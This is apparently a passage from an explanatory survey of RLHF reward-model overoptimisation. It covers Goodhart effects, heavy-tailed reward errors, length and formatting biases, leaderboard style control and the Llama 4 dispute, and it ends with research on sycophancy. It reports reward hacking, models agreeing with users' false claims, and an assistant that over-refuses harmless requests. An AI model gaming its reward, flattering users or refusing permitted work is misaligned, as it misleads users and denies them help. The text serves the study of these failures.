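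It is less plausible for abortion or religion, and PRISM's participants were far more divided on how much an AI system's values should match their own. But sorting requests by topic would miss some problems. A question about college admissions looks routine, yet the averaged answer could lead a low-income student to miss out on a grant. In that case, the simplest remedy may be for the chatbot to ask about the student's finances before it answers. Her circumstances are then no longer hidden context, so raters can judge which reply is best for someone in her position.

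## What optimisation does to errors in a reward model

Training a policy on a reward model's scores can make the policy worse even if raters agree about what they want and never misreport it, and the scores are right on average. Training pushes the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores, which are more likely than other outputs to be overrated.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a reward model's score for each reply is the reply's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the system draws 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply scores 2.5 on average, but its true quality averages only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error, even though the errors of all 16 replies average about zero.

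In general, if quality and error are normal and independent with mean 0,

E[quality | score] = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, no matter how many replies the system draws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this as the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

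This kind of noise makes the score too optimistic, but true quality still rises with the score because on average it is half the score. True quality can fall as the score rises if the errors are larger for some outputs than for others. Suppose 99% of replies are ordinary, with quality distributed as before, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are strange replies whose true quality is always −2, and the model's errors on them have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.

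Best-of-16 still works well here because 16 replies seldom include a strange one. The kept reply has an average quality of about 1.7. Among 10,000 replies, about 100 are strange, and the most overrated of them scores 5.5 on average, while the best ordinary reply scores about 3.9. Best-of-10,000 therefore keeps a strange reply about nine times in ten. Average quality drops to about −1.5, which is worse than picking a reply at random, even though the reward model's scores were right on average for both ordinary and strange replies.

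### When a trait spreads

The formula for the optimal policy shows which traits optimisation will favour. Let g(y) measure some trait of an output, such as whether it contains a list. Write w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) for the factor by which the optimal policy reweights each output, and E₀ for an average over the starting policy's outputs. The optimal policy's average of g is then E₀[g·w]/E₀[w]. Subtracting the starting average gives

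E_π[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g·w] − E₀[g]·E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w].

The denominator is always positive, so a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the starting policy's outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and use it to explain how biased labels can make a chatbot more agreeable, but the identity applies to any trait. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so β = 0.25 here is 4 in their paper, where a large β means strong optimisation.

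For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the change in its share is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E₀[w],

where p is the starting share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without the trait. Suppose 20% of outputs have the trait, and it earns them 0.5 more reward than otherwise identical outputs. That is a mild preference, since a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters would choose the output with the trait. At β = 0.25, the trait multiplies an output's weight by exp(0.5/0.25) = 7.4, and its new share is

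0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8) ≈ 65%.

At β = 1 the share would rise only to 29%, and at β = 0.1 it would reach 97%.

A trait can spread just because it is correlated with reward. If accurate answers score well and happen to contain more lists, lists will spread too. A rare trait spreads little under weak optimisation, because p(1 − p) is small when few outputs have it, but strong optimisation can still make it common. With the same 0.5 advantage, a trait that starts in one output in a thousand stays below 1% of outputs at β = 0.25 but reaches 96% at β = 0.05.

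Under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if outputs with it score higher on average than outputs without it, and less common if they score lower. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose outputs without the trait all score 0, while 90% of those with it score −0.5 and the other 10% score 1. Outputs with the trait then score lower on average, and under weaker optimisation, at β = 1, their share falls from 20% to 17%. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.25, it rises to 58%. A developer who tested only β = 1 would expect further optimisation to remove the trait.

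Best-of-N obeys a similar identity. Let U(y) be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than y. To be kept, an output has to beat N − 1 others, which happens with probability U^(N−1) if ties are rare, and it has N chances to be drawn. Its weight is therefore N·U^(N−1), and the change in the trait is

N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

With N = 10, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about nine times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. The weight depends only on an output's rank, not on the size of the gaps between scores. The KL distance given earlier for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, follows from the same weight. It is the average of log(N·U^(N−1)) over the kept outputs, where log U averages −1/N because U is the highest of N random ranks.

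Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they first measured whether a reward model scored replies that agreed with the user higher, on average, than replies that corrected the user. As N grew, best-of-N selected replies that agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The result is more convincing because they had measured the scores on replies from a different model than the one best-of-N sampled from.

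### The experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because every point on a curve takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

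The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a sets the early gain and b the later decline, with different values for each method and reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since KL is d squared, a system that goes to four times the best KL has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

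With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly, and the effect of size was smooth enough to predict. More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

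A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covered only two sizes, so it could have missed a trend.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. Each training step changes the previous step's policy, and some of that change is unrelated to the reward. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. When gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

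Independent normal errors can't explain why the gold score fell, because with such errors it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy's outputs moving away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. The strange replies in the earlier example have the same effect.

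The gold model's labels were free of rater fatigue, inconsistency and disagreement, so these human failings did not cause the decline. The experiment doesn't measure the further gap between what real raters choose and what they or the designers want. The gold and proxy models were also all versions of GPT-3 and may have shared some errors, in which case the gold model's scores would understate the damage.

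### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. When N is large, the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original policy is roughly log N. Gains therefore grow with the square root of KL even when the judge is perfect. The number of labels also limits gains, because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and so can't support more selection than picking the best of 2M.

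With a KL budget of K, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of outputs that would be relevant replies to a given prompt. Labels about other outputs don't help with that prompt. They also show that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly as log(pM). If p is constant, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million doubles the KL worth spending and raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

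They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N had the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern held, with a slightly weaker fit, when a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking.

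A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data don't distinguish between the two curves for the smallest proxy. With the larger proxies, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. Either way, returns diminish very quickly. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show what more labels on the same prompts would do. It also used no human labels and trained no policy. The formula gives a rate of growth but not the location of the peak, which a developer still has to find.

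### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods at seven values of β. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

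As KL grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When β was small, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less, and it hardly declined at all with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two outputs instead of an ever larger one. A length correction did not prevent the decline in the mid-sized model. GPT-4's preferences may differ from people's, so the exact position of the peaks is uncertain.

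The comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined, because the training loss depends only on how the policy changes the odds between the two outputs in each pair. Suppose there are three possible replies, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B equally often. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The loss is lowest when A and B stay equally likely, whether the policy gives each of them half the time or gives each 1% of the time and C the other 98%. Rafailov and colleagues found in a small artificial task that all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

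Among models of the same size, how well a model predicted raters' choices also had no clear relationship to the quality of its summaries, so a developer watching the usual training statistics might not notice the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, concludes that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, direct preference optimisation and selection among finished outputs.

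### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then earn an enormous average reward by very rarely giving a vastly overrated output and otherwise behaving as before.

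Let q be the starting policy's chance of giving an output that scores at least t. Raising that chance to a small α, and leaving everything else in proportion, produces a KL divergence from the starting policy of roughly α·log(α/q). Suppose scores are so heavy-tailed that q = 1/t². For t = 1,000, q is one in a million. Raising the chance to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, less a negligible loss elsewhere, with a KL divergence below 0.1. For t = 1,000,000, the policy needs such an output only once in 100,000 replies to add as much reward, and the KL divergence is below 0.0002. More extreme errors can therefore be exploited with less KL divergence. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

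Such a policy earns a very high reward and has a very small KL divergence from the policy it started from, but is no more useful than that policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit. However, they doubt that errors are independent in practice. In the example with strange replies, the errors were normally distributed but concentrated in bad outputs, which was enough to make quality fall.

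The two reward models tested appeared to be light-tailed. Their scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The tests also included an automated search for text with unusually high scores. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. So extreme errors probably don't explain the declines seen so far. But two models are limited evidence about others, and rewards from other sources might behave differently. Capping the reward would rule out this failure.

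Even if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, training might never find a policy that exploits them. The proof shows only that such policies exist, and a one-in-a-million output rarely appears during training.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Errors in the reward model cause these problems, but reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy even with a perfectly accurate reward model, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves. Perfect accuracy is enough for best-of-N, because a model that ranks every output correctly always picks the best.

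Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, which ranking accuracy does not measure. If all the outputs the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, the policy learns slowly. Razin and colleagues show that the minimum training time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the scores across the policy's outputs, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes that minimum ten times longer. A reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong can still produce fast progress if it scores one good output far above all the others.

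In their main experiment, they again used another reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained five reward models that correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs, and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave the outputs similar scores. All six used a common scale. Training on the perfectly accurate model improved true quality markedly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect models improved true quality more than training on the true quality score itself.

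After one round of training, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general, because they come from only six models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Over longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and could fall, so accuracy matters more the longer a developer intends to train.

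Which reward model is best also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. Training with the reward model whose scores were most widely spread increased its reward the most, but that reward model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise accordingly. Reward models that were accurate on standard test pairs but not on the policy's own outputs worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation. A leaderboard that tests every reward model on the same fixed outputs can't detect this dependence on the policy.

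### Penalties, stopping and ensembles

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage by limiting every change to the policy. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.25 to 1 keeps the trait at 29% of outputs instead of 65%, but it would hold back a useful trait with the same starting share and reward just as much. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, as stopping training early would, though they warn that this result may depend on other training settings.

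Stopping early is simpler, but the developer has to know when to stop. The proxy score keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so someone has to judge the policy's outputs independently at intervals during training. That takes far fewer human judgements than training does, but small differences between successive versions are hard to detect. Stopping at the KL where quality peaked in an earlier run is also risky, because the peak depends on the reward model's size and data and on the optimisation method.

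Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If quality and error have equal variance, a single model gives a selected output whose score advantage is half due to real quality. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this share to 83%. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models raises it to only 63%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

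In an experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), ensembles of small reward models stayed close to their best performance through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, even though 25% of the labels were wrong and the KL penalty was light. The paper concludes that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it, because all the models in an ensemble can make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when each model had been pretrained separately than when the models differed only in their final training.

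Pretraining each reward model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. But the more the models share, the more errors they are likely to have in common.

A developer can use disagreement within an ensemble by subtracting a penalty from the scores of outputs on which the models disagree, or by taking the lowest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this general approach as penalising regions where the reward estimate is less trustworthy. It would work well against the strange replies if the models erred on them independently. However, it would also discourage the policy from producing good but unfamiliar outputs, and it does nothing about errors on which the models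 agree.

### Fresh comparisons on the new policy's outputs

The most direct remedy is to ask raters about the policy's current outputs, update the reward model and continue training. The new comparisons cover the kinds of output that optimisation has made common, where the reward model's errors matter most. Without them, the policy can learn the wrong behaviour, as when Christiano and colleagues' Pong player learned to play endless rallies from comparisons gathered only at the start.

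Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Split a training run of total distance d into k rounds, each covering d/k and each with a new reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term is the gain from the extra rounds. It grows with the distance travelled, so fresh labels help most in long runs. It grows only with the logarithm of *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Extra rounds do not remove the loss reflected in *a*, which Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise. The formula must fail for very large *k*, since ever shorter rounds would otherwise bring unlimited improvement. Gao and colleagues had not tested the estimate.

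*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes how developers who collect comparisons repeatedly can train each new reward model on the latest comparisons alone or include the earlier ones. Using only the latest risks losing information from earlier raters about outputs that the policy has stopped producing but could return to. Using all of them makes each round of training slower, so one compromise is to sample from every round and keep the total constant.

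Each round also needs more human time, and the labels may become less informative. As the policy improves, its outputs become more alike in quality, and raters are least consistent on close pairs. New comparisons also correct only the errors that raters notice. If the reward model overrates long answers because its data contained few of them, raters who see rambling replies can mark them down, but the new labels will repeat any bias that the raters share.

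## Length, formatting and confident tone

A superficial trait makes raters prefer an output without improving its quality. Researchers can test for one by changing only that trait, keeping quality the same, and checking whether the preference changes. If raters prefer a version of an answer padded with repetition, length is misleading them. If raters are indifferent but the reward model scores the padded version higher, the bias arose in fitting the reward model, and more careful raters would not remove it.

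It is hard to vary length, formatting or tone while keeping quality the same, because the same trait can be superficial for one request and part of the quality for another. A longer answer may be better because it contains a fact that the shorter one lacks, so a preference for it isn't necessarily evidence of length bias. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a rater who prefers the list is judging quality correctly. But turning an argument into bullet points removes the words that connect its steps, and a rater who likes the neat layout may not notice the loss. Jargon can save a doctor time but confuse a patient. A confident tone is useful if the system sounds confident only when it is likely to be right.

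### How raters read two answers

A rater can see which of two answers is longer before reading either. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what 300 people read by showing them blurred text that became legible under the mouse pointer and logging which words each person uncovered and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

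Raters rarely skipped the beginning of a reply, but they skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the reply they rejected. They reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the reply they ended up choosing. The researchers suspect that raters recognise the weaker reply early and stop reading it. Stopping early saves effort when a reply goes wrong in its first line, but it also means missing a mistake in the last paragraph.

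People who disagreed about a pair of replies had read about as much of the text as people who agreed. Skimming could still cause errors, because two people who skim can agree on the wrong reply. The experiment shows that raters leave parts of replies unread, but it didn't vary length or formatting, so it doesn't show which cues they use instead. Raters also had to uncover the text with a mouse, which may have changed how they read.

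### Confident answers and missed errors

Checking facts takes more effort than most other parts of a rater's job. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 outputs and another to rate the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating the most, while false statements lowered it much less.

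Researchers varied the tone of a language model's answers by adding a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. In a sample that the researchers also checked, crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for authoritative answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers in the model's ordinary tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

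The instruction changed what the answers claimed as well as how they sounded, so this is an imperfect test for a superficial trait. The researchers partly corrected for that with their own checks, though they concede that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. They also excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%.

Asking raters about errors separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these replies as less factual, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of factual accuracy.

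Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because better answers sound more assertive. At the same quality rating, Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores by another method. Because the two models also differ in other ways, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

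### How much of the gain from RLHF was length

Length is easy for a reward model to learn because it can be measured the same way for every prompt, whereas what makes an answer good varies by question. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this in three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from votes on technical answers. RLCD took its prompts from Anthropic's dataset, but a program generated a better and a worse reply to each, so no person chose between them.

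WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training comparison. On most comparisons, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the raters had.

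RLHF made the answers longer. To control for length, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards within each bin. On the WebGPT dataset, very little of the reward gain remained among answers of similar length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate when trained on length alone |
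|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers generated before training were as long as those generated after it. The share was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

The last column comes from an experiment without a reward model. The researchers rewarded each output by the formula

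1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest when the output has a target length L. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a learned reward model. For WebGPT, then, a model fitted to nearly 20,000 human comparisons was hardly more useful than a token count.

The language models that judged these contests may themselves favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from WebGPT's starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the extra length may therefore have improved the answers.

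### Where reward models and people disagree

The test for a superficial trait can also separate a reward model's bias from the raters'. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and then rewrite each result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, not a rewrite with the original, so that a general liking for rewritten text wouldn't affect the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

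The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists nearly as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, where they chose the jargon-heavy and vague versions much more often than people did.

The reward models may have learned to prefer jargon from their training data, where raters chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply in a pair contained it. Technical language may accompany expertise in ordinary data, so raters could have been right to choose those replies. But the reward models seem to have learned to reward the language itself, which people didn't value when it was the only difference. The experiment can't show whether the preference for lists is a bias that people and models share or a correct judgement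 that the lists were easier to read.

The rewrites sometimes changed the quality of the answers. In one published example, the short answer lists two benefits of exercise, better cardiovascular health and less stress. The longer version adds a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol, so someone could reasonably prefer it for its content. Vague rewrites often removed useful detail, so a reward model that scores them higher is favoring less informative answers, which is worse than being swayed by a harmless feature.

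Image generators can drift in a similar way. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, to score highly on a model of people's aesthetic ratings. Most of the highest-rated pictures in that model's training data were artworks. As the score rose, the generator's pictures of animals moved away from photographs towards drawings and other stylised art. The aesthetic model bases its score only on the picture, not the request, so it rewards a drawing even when the user wants a photograph.

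### Leaderboards built on votes

Developers also optimise for preference comparisons when they compete on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes, so a trait that wins votes raises a model's rank.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the site's organisers, describes a way to control for style. It adds the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the formula:

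log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here s is a model's score, each z is a normalised difference in one style feature, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. Each model has its own score, so the weights mostly reflect how a model's results change when its replies are longer or more heavily formatted than usual relative to its opponents'.

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If the differences are in standard deviations, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally good model's reply wins 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer replies contain more lists.

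| Model | Rank by votes | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at individual contests between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It pointed to GPT-4o mini's lists and line breaks, and to Claude's tendency to refuse slightly too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals, and leaving out the refusals is reasonable if the requests were harmless.

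Style control can also correct too much. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and more likely to be right, and the formula may count votes won by correctness as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials, which would vary style independently of the answer's content.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena score of 1417. In launch text reproduced by Willison (2025), Meta credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. Testers soon noticed that this wasn't the model Meta had released. LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests.

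*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 gave consistently longer and more formatted replies in the contests, with frequent emoticons. Controlling for style moved it from second place to fifth. The released version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also labelled the version experimental. Still, the score appeared in an announcement of a model that developers could download, and many would have assumed that it described that model.

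Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions, since the experimental one was still fifth after the correction. It may also have been better at conversation or had other traits that voters liked. When Arena added emoji and emotional tone to its controls later that month, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

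Despite its low rank by votes, the released model ranked 15th of 101 models at release on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. That rank can't be compared directly with LMArena's because the two lists cover different models.

Private testing gives developers another way to raise a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their measured scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This is the same selection effect as in best-of-N, and it would occur even if no variant had been tuned for style. Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every variant's score. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

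### Penalties, balanced data and paired examples

The simplest remedy for length bias is to penalize each extra token when computing the reward. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training with a length penalty failed to increase the reward on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, it cut the average reply from 94 tokens to 72, but the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. The AI judges' bias toward longer replies may have lowered that win rate. A length penalty also reduces the reward for a useful explanation as much as for repetition of the same length.

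Balancing the data means discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. On Stack, this produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. But on WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation between length and reward hardly changed.

Another method worked better on WebGPT. The researchers added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a good answer to a different question. Length doesn't help to rank these pairs, so the model has to identify the relevant answer. The correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly.

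Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual training pairs to target particular traits. They started with comparisons in which neither reply had the trait, and had GPT-4o add it to the reply that raters had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen reply to this new version. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and its score on a general test of reward models barely changed.

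For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 pairs, that increase could be chance, but overcorrection is plausible. In each new pair, the altered reply was already the worse one, so the model learns to associate lists with bad answers, when it should learn that lists make no difference in themselves. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs only one reply has a list, and that reply wins 655 times. Adding 310 pairs in which the reply with the list loses equalizes wins and losses, and adding more creates a bias against lists. Where lists help readers, even an equal split would be the wrong target.

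A cleaner method would rewrite a response to change only one trait, such as length, and label the two versions a tie, which trains the reward model to give both the same score. Someone would still have to check that the rewrite hadn't changed the quality.

### Length bias in 2026

Newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of about 0.27 to 0.37 on the RewardBench 2 test, in models whose training was meant to prevent length bias. These correlations alone don't prove bias, because some longer answers are better. When the researchers tried one correction on a new kind of data, it instead raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

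*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. It adjusts the reward model when it scores an answer, without retraining it. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a stricter test built from Arena votes. The test includes only pairs in which the user preferred the shorter reply, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors longer replies will get these pairs wrong, but a model that always chose the shorter reply would get a perfect score.

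Correcting one trait can also increase another, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). A simplified example shows how. Suppose quality, length and the use of lists vary independently among the starting policy's outputs, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is

quality + length + ½ · lists.

With a KL divergence of 4.5, the optimal policy raises average quality by 2, length by 2 and lists by 1. If the developer removes length from the reward and allows the same KL divergence, quality rises by 2.7 instead of 2, lists rise by 1.3 instead of 1, and length doesn't rise. The correction is worth making because quality improves. If the developer keeps β the same instead, the KL divergence falls and the correction doesn't add more lists.

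A developer who corrects for length should therefore check the newly trained policy's outputs for the other traits as well.

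## Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, when accuracy or sound judgement does not support doing so. Unlike length, agreement cannot be measured from the answer alone, because the same answer can agree with one user and contradict another. A reward model that favours sycophancy may therefore give high scores to opposite answers to the same question, depending on what each user seems to believe.

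Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. When a user added a hesitant wrong guess to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants could also all identify who wrote 15 famous poems, but when a user credited one to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, they often repeated the mistake without correcting it.

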